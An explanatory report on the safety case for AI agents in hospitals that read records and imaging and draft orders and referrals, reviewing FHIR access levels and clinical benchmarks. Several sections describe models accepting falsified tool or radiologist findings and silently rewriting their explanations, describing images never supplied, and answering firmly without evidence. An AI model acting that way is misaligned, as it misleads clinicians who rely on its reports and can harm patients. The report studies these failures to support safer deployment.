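# The safety case for AI agents that order tests, read imaging and issue referrals in hospitals

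## How orders and referrals work, and what a tool-using model adds

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works through a task by using software tools and reading each result before choosing its next step. Hospitals and their software suppliers are connecting language models to the electronic health record (EHR), the system clinicians use to view patient data, order tests and medicines, and refer patients to other clinicians. A connected model can look up a blood result, prepare a scan request or, if the hospital allows it, put a patient on a specialist's waiting list.

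A safety case addresses whether a hospital should allow an AI agent to order tests, read imaging or issue referrals. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A general claim that an agent is safe would not qualify, because the hospital has to show that it is safe for that use and setting.

### A raised potassium, without AI

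Consider a 72-year-old man on a medical ward with pneumonia. He takes ramipril, a blood pressure medicine that can raise potassium. His morning blood test shows a potassium of 6.1 millimoles per litre; most laboratories set the upper limit of normal between 5.0 and 5.5. High potassium can disturb the rhythm of the heart, but this result may be false. Red blood cells are full of potassium, and if they burst during collection or transport, the level in the sample rises even though the level in his body has not. So the ward doctor quickly wants a heart tracing and a second sample.

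Tests and referrals both need an order, which is an instruction in the patient's record to carry out some part of their care. Local law and hospital policy determine who may give one. Doctors can, and in many places so can nurse practitioners and physician assistants. A ward nurse can often enter an order for a repeat potassium test under a standing protocol, or on a doctor's spoken instruction, which the doctor signs afterwards.

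To order a blood test, a doctor opens the patient's chart, picks the test from a catalogue and enters how urgent it is, when the sample is due and why the test is needed. This creates a draft order, which hospital staff often call "pended", and it has no effect until an authorised person signs it. Once the doctor signs, the order appears on the list of a nurse or phlebotomist, who checks the patient's wristband, draws the blood and labels the tube at the bedside. The laboratory scans the label, runs the sample, checks it for burst cells and releases the result into the record. If the value is dangerous, laboratory staff also phone the ward. The result goes to the ordering doctor's in-basket, the queue of EHR items awaiting her attention, and by default she is responsible for acting on it.

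That duty is easily missed when shifts change. If the result comes back at eight in the evening and her shift ended at seven, the covering doctor has to know to expect it. This is a handoff, a point where responsibility for the next step passes between people or, once a hospital installs agents, between an agent and a person. If the handoff works and the repeat value is 6.0 from a clean sample, the covering doctor stops the ramipril and orders treatment, and each of those orders starts another chain of steps.

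Over the following days the potassium settles, but the patient's kidney function does not return to its earlier level, and the ward team wants a kidney specialist's opinion. A referral is a request for another clinician or service to answer a question about a patient or take on part of their care. The doctor writes down the question, the relevant results, the current medicines and the urgency, and signs the referral. Staff at the kidney clinic read it and can accept it, decline it, send it back for missing information, or answer it as an e-consult, a written reply based on the record without seeing the patient. If they accept, someone books an appointment, the patient attends and the specialist writes back. The referral is properly closed only when the clinician who asked has read the advice and acted on it.

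Electronic referrals work in much the same way. The company Redox links health record systems, and its documentation page *ServiceRequest $servicerequest-create* lists the steps available to systems that share the 360X referral standard: submit, accept, decline, complete or cancel. Somebody still has to take each step. A missed blood test will probably be noticed on the next ward round, but a referral can sit unread for weeks while each side assumes the other is dealing with it.

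### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and the software around it makes it an agent. That software gives the model an instruction and a list of tools with descriptions. When the model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to other software, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another tool call or a final answer.

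Suppose the ward doctor tells an agent to check the morning's results for the man with pneumonia and prepare any follow-up. The first tool call retrieves the day's blood results, including the potassium of 6.1. The second retrieves earlier potassium values, which show a normal level a week ago. The third retrieves his current medicines, including the ramipril. If the agent has a tool for drafting orders, a fourth call drafts one for a repeat sample. The agent finishes with a short note to the doctor.

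Nobody wrote that sequence in advance. If the first result had carried a laboratory comment about burst cells, the agent might have gone straight to the repeat sample without looking at the medicines. EHRs have long run fixed rules, such as an alert whenever potassium passes a threshold, which do the same thing every time. Agents are attractive because they are flexible, but this also makes them harder to test, since a tester cannot list every path beforehand.

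In a short review of clinical AI agents, Ardic (2026) lists this adaptation to intermediate results among the features that distinguish agents from older decision support. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard for clinical deployment rather than a built-in capability, so a hospital that wants it has to supply it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a wider definition in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counting a system as an agent if it had any one of four properties: looped steps, calls to outside tools, memory kept between steps, or several modules with delegated roles. Vendors use the term even more loosely. A product with "agent" in its name may do little more than turn a recorded conversation into a note, so the name is a poorer guide than what the software can do to the record.

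### Reading from the record and writing to it

Software commonly reads and writes health records through a standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), though Xu and colleagues describe research agents that instead query patient databases in code such as SQL or Python. FHIR divides the record into resources, three of which cover most of the potassium example. An Observation holds a measurement, such as the value of 6.1. A ServiceRequest holds a request for something to be done. Oracle's *ServiceRequest REST Endpoints*, documentation for another large record system, includes diagnostic procedures, referrals and consults in this resource, but not medicines. Those go in a MedicationRequest, which covers both the supply of a drug and the instructions for giving it.

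A FHIR read retrieves a copy of data without changing the chart, as when an agent requests a patient's potassium Observations. A FHIR write changes the chart by creating, updating or deleting a resource. The next person to open the chart sees the change, and other software may respond to it.

A single word can determine whether a write is harmless or consequential. Every ServiceRequest must have a status, and the values permitted by the *US Core Implementation Guide* from HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, include "draft" and "active". The hospital's own system decides which values it will accept from which software.

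Epic, the largest supplier of hospital record systems in the United States, limits what outside software can order through its published interfaces. Epic's *By Interface Type* shows that outside software can read and search laboratory Observations, but it labels the general entries for creating a ServiceRequest or a MedicationRequest "Unsigned Order". An agent using these interfaces can prepare the order for the repeat potassium test but cannot put it into effect. The list covers only some of Epic's interfaces, though, and other companies offer more direct routes. Redox, for example, describes its equivalent operation as placing a new order in the connected system.

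### Four levels of access

It helps to sort integrations by the most that the agent can do, because the safeguards a hospital needs depend heavily on this.

| Level | What the agent may do | In the potassium case | What stands between an error and the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | Find and arrange what the record holds | Lists the potassium values and current medicines | A clinician who decides what the facts mean and what to do |
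| Advise | Recommend a step | Suggests a repeat sample and a review of ramipril | A clinician who must agree and then enter the order |
| Prepare a draft | Write an order or referral that has no effect yet | Creates an unsigned order for the repeat sample | A clinician's review and signature |
| Act | Write something that takes effect at once | Places the order, and the nurse's list updates | Automatic checks, and whoever notices later |

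Read-only agents and agents that advise need the same technical permission, since neither writes to the chart, but they fail differently. The typical danger with a summary is omission. If it leaves out the patient's ramipril, nothing in the text prompts the doctor to question it. Advice at least gives her a claim to assess, and she still has to open the right chart and choose the test herself, which gives her another chance to notice that something is wrong.

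A draft is meant to save the doctor the work of composing an order, but the doctor must still check it. Checking is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. The agent also needs permission to write to the patient record, so a fault can leave a draft in the wrong patient's chart even if nobody signs it. When an agent may act without sign-off (an authorised clinician's review and approval before a draft takes effect), the hospital has to rely on limits set beforehand and on detecting errors afterwards.

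Moving from giving advice to placing orders is the largest of these changes. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who helped build a test of agents in a simulated record, described the contrast in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents* (2025): "Chatbots say things. AI agents can do things." If a chatbot wrongly writes that the man's potassium is low and that he needs supplements, nothing happens unless someone acts on it, and the doctor can check the chart and ignore the advice. If an agent orders the supplements, the request goes to a pharmacist and then a nurse, who each have some reason to assume that a doctor has already considered it. Either may catch the mistake, and pharmacists often do, but the man will get the potassium unless someone intervenes.

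### Why the whole integration is the thing to judge

The same model can operate at any of the four levels, with very different risks at each. Even a high test score applies only to the model with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. The Stanford team's test environment was a virtual record with 100 patient profiles. A real hospital has its own test catalogue, its own rules about who may sign, and staff who may not check their in-baskets at the weekend. A safety case that covered only the model would miss these factors.

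Epic's terms of use for outside developers make them solely responsible, as between themselves and Epic, for how their products interact with hospitals' systems. The terms list other things that can go wrong, including data saved incorrectly to patient records, inappropriate prescribing of narcotics and slower response times from the record system. A product could save data incorrectly or slow the system down even if its model were perfectly competent.

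What an agent can do also depends on how it accesses the record. Brendan Keeler, a specialist in connecting health systems, argued at an industry conference in November 2026 that software operating a user interface can sometimes reach more of a workflow than software using a formal interface (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). An agent that clicks through screens like a human user is not subject to the "Unsigned Order" restriction. It has the same limits as the account it logs in with, so if that account can sign orders, the agent can in principle sign them too.

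### How far deployment has come

By late 2026, AI routinely reads charts in many American hospitals, and ordinary commercial products now draft orders. More than 300 health systems use Epic's chart summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). In February, Epic released a tool that listens to the visit, drafts the clinician's note and queues orders based on the conversation. An Epic vice president told Healthcare Dive that clinicians must review suggested orders before placing them. By August the tool was live in more than 70 specialties, though that figure does not measure how many clinicians use it for orders as well as notes. The same month, four clinicians at Ochsner Health in Louisiana began using a fuller redesign of the office visit. Epic says the software drafted orders for the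 ointments and medicines that one of them had discussed with a patient recovering from heart surgery.

In February, Oracle (2026) announced a similar capability for the United States that drafts orders for laboratory tests, imaging, prescriptions and follow-up appointments, which physicians then review and approve. Oracle's current product page still describes help with tracking and organising referrals as "planned".

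Scheduling and phone calls are the clearest examples of AI products already acting without a clinician's signature. According to TechTarget, Epic has described a tool that reads the follow-up advice in a chest X-ray report, enters it in the record and can schedule the appointment. Scheduling is a more limited action than ordering a medicine, but a wrong or missing appointment can still delay a cancer diagnosis. In December, Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina was extending an AI voice agent for its nurse triage line to all eight of its locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, according to Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*. That figure does not measure whether callers who needed a nurse reached one in time.

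Published research so far offers little help with that sort of question. Xu and colleagues found the field concentrated in benchmarks and controlled tests, and Ardic, writing in November, found relatively little prospective evaluation in routine care. Meanwhile, agents are gaining more connections to hospital software. Agent Factory, Epic's platform for hospitals to build their own agents, has early adopters now and is due for wide release in 2027. Epic also plans to let outside agents connect to its software that year through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI applications to data and tools. Deans reported that the executive who announced this did not specify which clinical functions those agents could reach.

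## Reading the patient record and imaging

An agent that drafts an order or a referral relies on what it has read in the chart, and it usually has to search for the relevant parts first. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used real hospital records that averaged about 9,000 FHIR resources per patient. Written out in full, an average record came to about 3 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than the models could take in at once.

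### How an agent finds a fact

A search usually specifies the patient and a type of resource, and often a code and a range of dates. To see whether the potassium of the man with pneumonia has been rising, an agent can request every Observation from the past month that has the code for blood potassium. It then doesn't have to guess whether the laboratory wrote "K", "potassium" or "serum potassium". Much of the chart is uncoded, though. If his family doctor stopped the ramipril last month and mentioned this only in a letter, the medicines list may still show the drug as current, and the agent would have to search the letters to learn that it was stopped.

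An agent can also miss data when results are long. Record systems often return long results in pages, and the software around the model may cut them short to save space, so an agent that reads only one page of potassium values could miss the latest one. Data can go out of date while the agent works. If a repeat potassium result comes back two minutes after the search, the agent will use the old value unless it checks again before writing an order.

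Lee and colleagues tested agents on 2,931 questions from clinicians, each about a single patient. The best agent answered 50.0% correctly. It used OpenAI's o4-mini, could search repeatedly, and could write short programs to sort and count what it had retrieved. Without the ability to write programs, it answered only 20% correctly. Three other models scored between 44% and 47% with the full set of tools, so accuracy depended more on the tools than on the model.

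The agent made some errors even though the data it needed was in the chart. For one question, it had to count how many times staff had recorded output from a patient's ostomy, a surgical opening that drains waste, since a certain date. It searched the patient's Procedures, found no match and answered 0. This database stores those measurements as Observations, and the correct answer was 68. For another question, the agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a stomach medicine, during the last hospital visit. It retrieved the right prescriptions but looked for the drug's name in an empty field, because each prescription was linked to a separate entry for the drug. It again answered 0, but the correct answer was 1.

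A doctor who sees "0" cannot tell whether the search failed or there was nothing to find. Often there is nothing to find, as was the case for about 24% of the benchmark's questions. For the man with pneumonia, a similar error could produce a note saying he takes nothing that raises potassium.

Training improves these scores a lot. In May 2026, Knorr, Müller and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* that a small open model, Qwen3-8B, scored 77% on this benchmark's 424 validation questions after they trained it on the benchmark by trial and error. Part of the gain came from learning how one server stores data. As Knorr and colleagues point out, two sites can record the same clinical fact in different places, so a hospital could not assume that the 77% would hold for its own records.

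### Finding the right entry and misreading it

An agent can also retrieve the right entry and misunderstand it. A MedicationRequest shows that somebody ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. A result with the status "entered in error" is not a negative result. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) has 18,000 questions about simulated patients that test distinctions like these. In the main experiment, published in November, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 40.7% of tasks. Success required the right answer, exactly the right supporting entries and, where it mattered, a complete search.

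The researchers then added a hint that FHIR marks a completed visit as "finished", and success rose to 51.3%. But the model's accuracy on questions where the chart held too little evidence to decide fell from 49.2% to 29.3%. Failed searches before the hint probably explain some of the drop. An agent that cannot find the visit finds no evidence and answers "insufficient evidence", which is sometimes correct by luck. Once the hint helps it find the visit, it may misread the entries. A hospital that scored only final answers would count a failed search as a success whenever the answer happened to be correct.

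Current systems are generally poor at recognising when a patient record cannot settle a question. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 cases, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer that, the agent needs the time of the scan, not the time of the order, which may be hours earlier. The best system, running GPT-5.5, reached the correct verdict in 76.1% of cases. When the record could not settle the question, the systems still gave a firm yes or no between 21% and 55% of the time.

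In one of these cases, a patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, but the record showed no sample of it, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection there. Thirteen of the 16 systems still gave a firm answer, and seven of those treated infection as ruled out. This mistake is especially bad for an agent that orders tests, because the obvious next step was to sample the fluid.

The reference verdicts should be treated with some caution. Three AI models voted on nearly all of them, and one of the three was GPT-5.5, so its own score may be inflated. Clinicians checked a sample of 70 verdicts and agreed with 64.

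Evidence also suggests that strong models search well. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) compared how models performed when they searched the raw record themselves and when they were given a pre-selected extract. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did better when they searched, including at predicting a patient's next diagnoses, medicines and orders. So a frontier model may be good at choosing evidence but still bad at noticing when it doesn't have enough.

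### ChatEHR, a chart reader in daily use

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatEHR, a chat window inside Stanford Medicine's record system. The clinician picks the types of data and the time range, and the software passes all matching data to a language model, so it mostly avoids searching. If the data is too long for the model, the software splits it into chunks, processes them in parallel and combines the answers. This design removes the risk of searching the wrong type of resource, but the model still doesn't receive diagnoses from before the chosen dates.

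Stanford opened ChatEHR to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers in September 2025. Over roughly the first three months, 1,075 people completed the training, users ran 23,000 sessions, and about 100 people used it on a given day. Such a tool can help most with long records. One user described a biopsy that almost 70 stains had failed to identify. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another institution, which led to a definite answer.

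About 30% of queries asked for a summary. In a sample of 719 summaries, Shah and colleagues estimated an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per summary. Hallucinations were statements with no support in the chart, and inaccuracies were statements that contradicted it, such as a lab value of 5.0 where the chart had 3.5. Half of the summaries had at most one error of either type. In the earlier pilot, the most common errors were events in the wrong order, confused numbers, actions credited to the wrong person, and wrong guesses about the overall plan of care.

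A second language model did the counting by comparing each part of a summary with up to 200 passages from the chart, and it could make mistakes too. The averages also give a misstated author the same weight as a misstated potassium level. More importantly, the method checks only what a summary contains, so it cannot detect omissions. User complaints are unlikely to make up for this, since only about 5% of users left feedback. Shah and colleagues worry that people will check the tool's output less as they grow used to it. They plan to link each extracted fact to its exact place in the record.

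### Three ways of reading a scan

A claim that an agent "reads imaging" can mean three different things. If the man with pneumonia has had a chest X-ray, the agent might read the radiologist's written report, send the image to a specialised imaging model and read its output, or interpret the image directly.

| Route | What the agent receives | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's report | A written description and conclusion | Whatever the radiologist missed or left out, and any way to check |
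| Specialised imaging model | A score, label or outline for a set finding | Every other finding, and often the degree of doubt |
| Direct view | The image, or a few slices of a larger scan | The slices nobody supplied, and any assurance that the answer came from the image |

Reading the report is the safest of these in one respect, because a trained person has looked at the whole image. MIRA, the emergency department agent in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026), read imaging reports rather than images. But about 3 to 5% of reports contain errors, according to *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review by Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026). Reports also depend on what the radiologist was asked. If the request mentioned only pneumonia, the radiologist may write little about an old rib fracture. Reports also take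 time, so an agent working at night may find only a preliminary version or none.

A specialised model can return a result within minutes, but only on the question it was built for. If the man's X-ray goes to a model that detects collapsed lungs, a low score gives the agent no information about his pneumonia. A general model that views the image directly isn't limited in this way, so no one has validated most of what it might describe.

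### An oncology agent that called imaging models

*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known agent to combine these routes. The agent used GPT-4 connected to a set of cancer tools. One group of models predicted genetic changes from microscope slides of tumours. Another model, MedSAM, outlined tumours on scans, and a version of GPT-4 that accepts images could write a report on a scan that lacked one. The agent also had a calculator, web search, a database of cancer mutations and about 6,800 medical documents.

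In one simulated case, the agent had two scans of the same tumour from different dates. It sent both to MedSAM, received the tumour's area in each, and used the calculator to work out that the tumour had grown by a factor of 2.14. It then based its treatment advice on that growth.

Across 20 simulated cases, the agent made 56 of the 64 required tool calls (87.5%). Experts had listed 109 points that good answers should include, and the agent supplied 87.2% of them, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. Four experts judged 245 of the agent's statements and found 16 wrong and another 6 potentially harmful. In two cases where a tool's result contradicted the mutations in the case description, the agent pointed out the conflict and recommended another genetic test.

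The gap between 87.2% and 30.3% shows that an agent can fetch and use facts that the answers depended on, which GPT-4 alone lacked because it had neither the tools nor the documents. It does not show that those facts were right. Ferber and colleagues had no reference outlines to check MedSAM against. They had trained and tested the slide models on data from the same public collection, and a radiologist had picked a single representative slice from each of the hospital's own scans. In a hospital, a person or a program would have to find that slice among hundreds.

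GPT-4 is far behind current models, yet few studies have directly followed up on this one. A review from May 2026, *Precision oncology*, found no other direct evidence for a truly autonomous oncology agent. Another from August, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, concluded that the study showed technical feasibility but not clinical effectiveness. Yi and colleagues describe a larger system in radiology, RadFabric, which coordinates 14 specialised chest X-ray models and two general models that read images. They found no prospective trial of it, or of any similar system, across several hospitals.

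### Why an imaging model's accuracy may not carry over

An agent that calls an imaging model inherits that model's limits. Regulators generally clear such a model as a medical device for one narrow use, such as finding bleeding on head CT scans of adults, and the agent may fail to detect when a case falls outside that use. The model's measured accuracy also depends on the scanners and patients in the original test. Accuracy can change over time too. Yi and colleagues report that ReclAIm, a system for monitoring imaging models, detected declines of up to 40.6% in 8 of 18 models.

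Even a model that performs exactly as advertised can mislead an agent if the condition is rare. Take an invented tool for collapsed lung with a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of X-rays that show one) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of those that do not). The chance that a flagged patient has the condition is the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

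Suppose a tool flags 90% of chest X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 10% of those that don't. In a test set where half the X-rays show a collapsed lung, 90% of the tool's flags are correct. This percentage is its positive predictive value (PPV). If an agent runs the tool on every chest X-ray in a hospital, where 1% show a collapsed lung, the PPV falls to 8.3%. Of every 1,000 X-rays, the tool flags 9 of the 10 that show a collapsed lung and 99 of the 990 that don't, so only 9 of its 108 flags are correct.

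A flag from this tool raises the chance of a collapsed lung from 1% to about 8%, which is a good reason for a radiologist to look at the image sooner. But if the agent reports the flag as "chest X-ray shows a collapsed lung" and drafts an urgent referral, that statement will be wrong 11 times out of 12. It also leaves out the score, the threshold and the tool's intended use, and the next reader has no way to recover them.

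Some published systems also have low positive predictive values (PPVs). Yi and colleagues describe a pipeline that looks for errors in radiology reports. Adding an extraction step and a verification step raised its PPV from 6.3% to 15.9%, which means about five out of six flags were still false alarms.

### When the tool is wrong

Even a capable agent may accept a false result from a tool. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested this outside medicine by corrupting what three tools returned to 14 models. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68% of the time for web search. Some models questioned the result in their written reasoning, or even stated the correct answer there.

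In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) tested four Claude models on 20 radiology questions. Each model first answered from the image alone, then answered again after the researchers supplied a false finding. When the finding came from an imaging tool, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned 83.3% of its correct answers, while Claude Opus 5 abandoned only 1 of its 13. When the same finding arrived as a sentence attributed to a radiologist, Opus 5 abandoned 10 of 13, and the other three models each abandoned more than 85%.

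These rates are rough because there were so few cases. The remark attributed to the radiologist also differed from the tool result in format and delivery, so the experiment cannot show that the word "radiologist" made the difference. Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool was right or wrong, which suggests that it was mostly ignoring the tool. That resistance would be a drawback in a hospital with a well-validated imaging model.

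The written explanations did not help reveal the problem. On one image, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally curved. After the false claim, it said the same image showed a loss of that curve and did not mention that its answer had changed. A doctor reading only the second explanation would see a confident account of the image. Any later step based on that account would rely on a false finding, and such errors can compound.

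Instructing an agent to verify tool results reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In the study by Roy and colleagues, one such instruction cut Haiku 4.5's rate from 83.3% to 50.0%. Other researchers have tried having the agent use several tools. *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) gives a chest X-ray agent six diagnostic tools and tells it to treat conflicting results as a sign of uncertainty, and *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) trains an agent to choose which tool to rely on for each type of question. Both approaches work best if the tools fail on different images, but tools trained on the same public data may well fail on the same ones.

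### Descriptions of images that were never there

Models that view images directly can also describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images but left the images out. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90 to 100% of the time when given the extra instructions that testers commonly add. The invented findings leaned towards disease. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose from missing images, its answers often included heart attacks and melanoma.

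In a hospital, a model could easily describe an X-ray it never received. If an upload fails and the agent's software does not report it, the model may produce a plausible reading anyway, and the text will look the same as a reading of an actual image.

The finding also gives reason to doubt the test scores that vendors might quote. Across six benchmarks, models kept on average 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images, because the wording of the questions revealed so much about the answers. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat the radiologists' average on that benchmark by more than 10%. To find out whether a model uses the images, a hospital should therefore rerun the same test without them and see how far the score falls.

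Training can reduce the problem here as well. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports a method that cut the rate of answers based on blank or unrelated images from 45–88% to 3–18% across 10 base models. It eliminated the failure for blank images, but the trained models also refused to answer for some valid images. The remaining errors came mainly from wrong images of the right kind, which are the ones a hospital is most likely to produce, such as another patient's chest X-ray or the same patient's from last year. A model may not notice that it has the wrong image, but ordinary software can compare the patient number and date on the image with those in the request before the model receives it.

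## Taking a history and turning conversation into draft orders

Before it drafts an order, an agent needs some information that is in neither the chart nor the scans. The man with pneumonia may use a salt substitute, which often contains potassium chloride, and this won't be in the record until somebody asks him. An agent can question him itself, or software can listen while a doctor talks to him and then draft the orders the doctor mentions.

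### When the agent asks the questions

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by practising clinicians. In each case, a second language model (GPT-5.4-mini) plays the patient from a clinician's script. The agent receives a short briefing, questions the patient, orders tests and records a diagnosis. Questions and tool calls both count towards its limit of 32 turns.

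The agent passes a case only if it meets four criteria:

- Its diagnosis matches the reference or an accepted alternative (D).
- It has called every required tool, such as the one for ordering a blood test (W).
- The details of its calls satisfy the case's action constraints (A).
- It has explicitly asked about every must-ask topic. Facts that the patient volunteers do not count.

D, W and A are each 1 or 0, and H is the share of must-ask topics covered, so the score for a case is:

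score = D × W × A × (1 if H = 1, otherwise 0)

A typical case has five required tools and four must-ask topics, and a single omission reduces the score to zero.

| Model | Passed overall | Correct diagnosis | All required tools called | Must-ask topics covered (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
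| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% |

A model passes a case only if its diagnosis is correct, so the second column minus the first gives the share of cases in which the model named the right disease but still failed. That share was 61.3% for Claude Opus 5, the best model overall.

An agent can make the right diagnosis and still assess the patient unsafely, because a doctor needs to know more than the diagnosis. Suppose an agent correctly concludes that ramipril raised the man's potassium. If it never ordered a heart tracing, nobody knows how urgently he needs treatment. If it never asked about salt substitutes, his potassium may rise again after he stops the ramipril. An agent can also often guess a common disease from the first few answers, but the questions it skips would have revealed the cases where the guess is wrong.

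Some of the omissions occurred because the agents ran out of turns. When Fang and colleagues raised the limit to 45 steps on a subset of 50 cases, Grok 4.7's pass rate rose from 22% to 50%, but Claude Opus 5's rose only from 34% to 36%.

Holding a conversation is also a separate skill from diagnosing. DeepSeek-v4-pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases correctly from a complete written summary but only 29.4% when it had to question the patient. GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation. A hospital therefore cannot use a vendor's score on written cases to predict how well an agent will take a history.

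### What a simulated patient and a checklist leave out

Thirty clinicians rated KlinikeBench's simulated conversations as slightly more human-like than reference dialogues (3.76 against 3.45 out of 5), but the results still depend on which model plays the patient. When GPT-5.4 played the patient instead of GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Opus 5's pass rate on 50 cases rose from 24% to 38%, and Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 8% to 24%. Some of this increase is chance, since each model tried each case once. Typed answers also leave out much of what a doctor would notice at the bedside, such as a patient who is too breathless to finish a sentence.

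The checklist confirms only that the name of each required tool appears in the log, not that the agent learned anything from the result. Many orders in the simulation return only an acknowledgement, and the drug interaction checker returns a made-up response. One small model passed a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, even though it made garbled statements during the conversation. The strict score can also be too harsh, because a competent clinician might leave out a required step.

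*TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, supports the main finding with a more demanding simulated patient. The simulated patient for MIRA, the emergency department agent, only answers questions, but this one also raises its own concerns. The agent has to respond to them while it records orders, referrals and follow-up plans. In November, the best configuration passed 23.4% of cases on clinical decisions, communication and tool use together. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions, but poor tool use lowered its overall score.

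Models that asked more questions tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. Zhu and colleagues caution that the questions may not have caused the errors, since longer replies contain more claims that can be wrong. Still, a hospital that tunes an agent to ask more questions should also check that what it tells patients is accurate and safe.

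### From a spoken sentence to a draft order

Most products that draft orders from speech leave the questioning to the clinician. Suppose the man sees his family doctor after leaving hospital, and she says, "Let's recheck your potassium next week, and maybe a scan if it doesn't settle." The software has to extract five things for each of the two tests.

| To extract | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
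| Test | Blood potassium | "A scan", type and body part unstated |
| Timing | Next week, counted from the visit | Some time after the repeat result |
| Condition | None | "If it doesn't settle" |
| Reason | High potassium in hospital, which may be only in the chart | Unstated, perhaps his poor kidney function |
| Is it an order? | Yes | Not yet |

The word "it" seems to refer to the potassium, but the doctor may be thinking of the man's kidneys, which an ultrasound scan could help to assess. The software should draft the blood test and record the scan as a conditional plan, because drafting the scan now could lead to one he doesn't need, and leaving it out would mean the plan exists only in the doctor's memory.

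*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how Hyperscribe, a commercial product from Canvas Medical, turns speech into orders. Hyperscribe first transcribes the audio and labels each speaker. It then identifies instructions, fills in the details of each one, and converts them into structured actions such as a laboratory order or a prescription. Because it logs each stage, a tester can see whether an error began in transcribing a word or in interpreting an instruction.

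*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) analysed 107 comments from clinicians over three months of live use of Hyperscribe. The most common theme, in 42 comments, was failure to produce the right structured actions, and complaints included treatment plans that were too short. Hyperscribe's median test score rose from 84% to about 95% over seven versions, mainly when newer models were introduced. But the clinicians who wrote the scoring criteria found it hard to write them for follow-up scheduling and imaging orders, so the 95% is weaker evidence about orders than about notes.

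### How accurately models extract orders

The main public test is a 2025 competition run by Microsoft researchers. *Overview of the MEDIQA-OE 2025 Shared Task on Medical Order Extraction* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) describes how six teams tried to extract 255 orders from 100 simulated consultations. For each order, the software had to give a description, a type (medication, laboratory, imaging or follow-up), a reason if there was one, and the lines of conversation the order came from.

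Deciding what counts as an order was part of the task. In the published example, the doctor starts a new heart failure medicine, asks for a blood sugar test and tells the patient to continue omeprazole for reflux. The first two count as orders, but the omeprazole does not, because the patient already takes it and the doctor did not explicitly renew the prescription.

The winning team used GPT-4 with detailed instructions and scored 81.8 out of 100 for matching orders. This F1 score falls when software misses orders or invents them. The reasons for the orders were much harder to get right, and the top score was 41.3, from a team using Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure probably understates performance, because it counts words shared with the reference answer and so penalises correct reasons that are worded differently.

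The format has no separate field for timing or conditions. In the same example, the doctor wants the blood sugar test in about a month, but the reference order reads only "hemoglobin a1c". A system could score perfectly on that order and still schedule the test for the wrong date.

In *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (Corbeil, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), models sometimes wrongly merged several laboratory tests into one order when the doctor had listed them together. The scoring then counted the other tests as missing.

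*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, October 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the same 100 conversations with a simple prompt. The model scored 70.1, below the GPT-4 system from a year earlier, which suggests that detailed instructions matter a lot for this task. Even when given the correct list of orders, it scored only 76.4, so part of the gap from 100 reflects the wording of orders and the scoring method.

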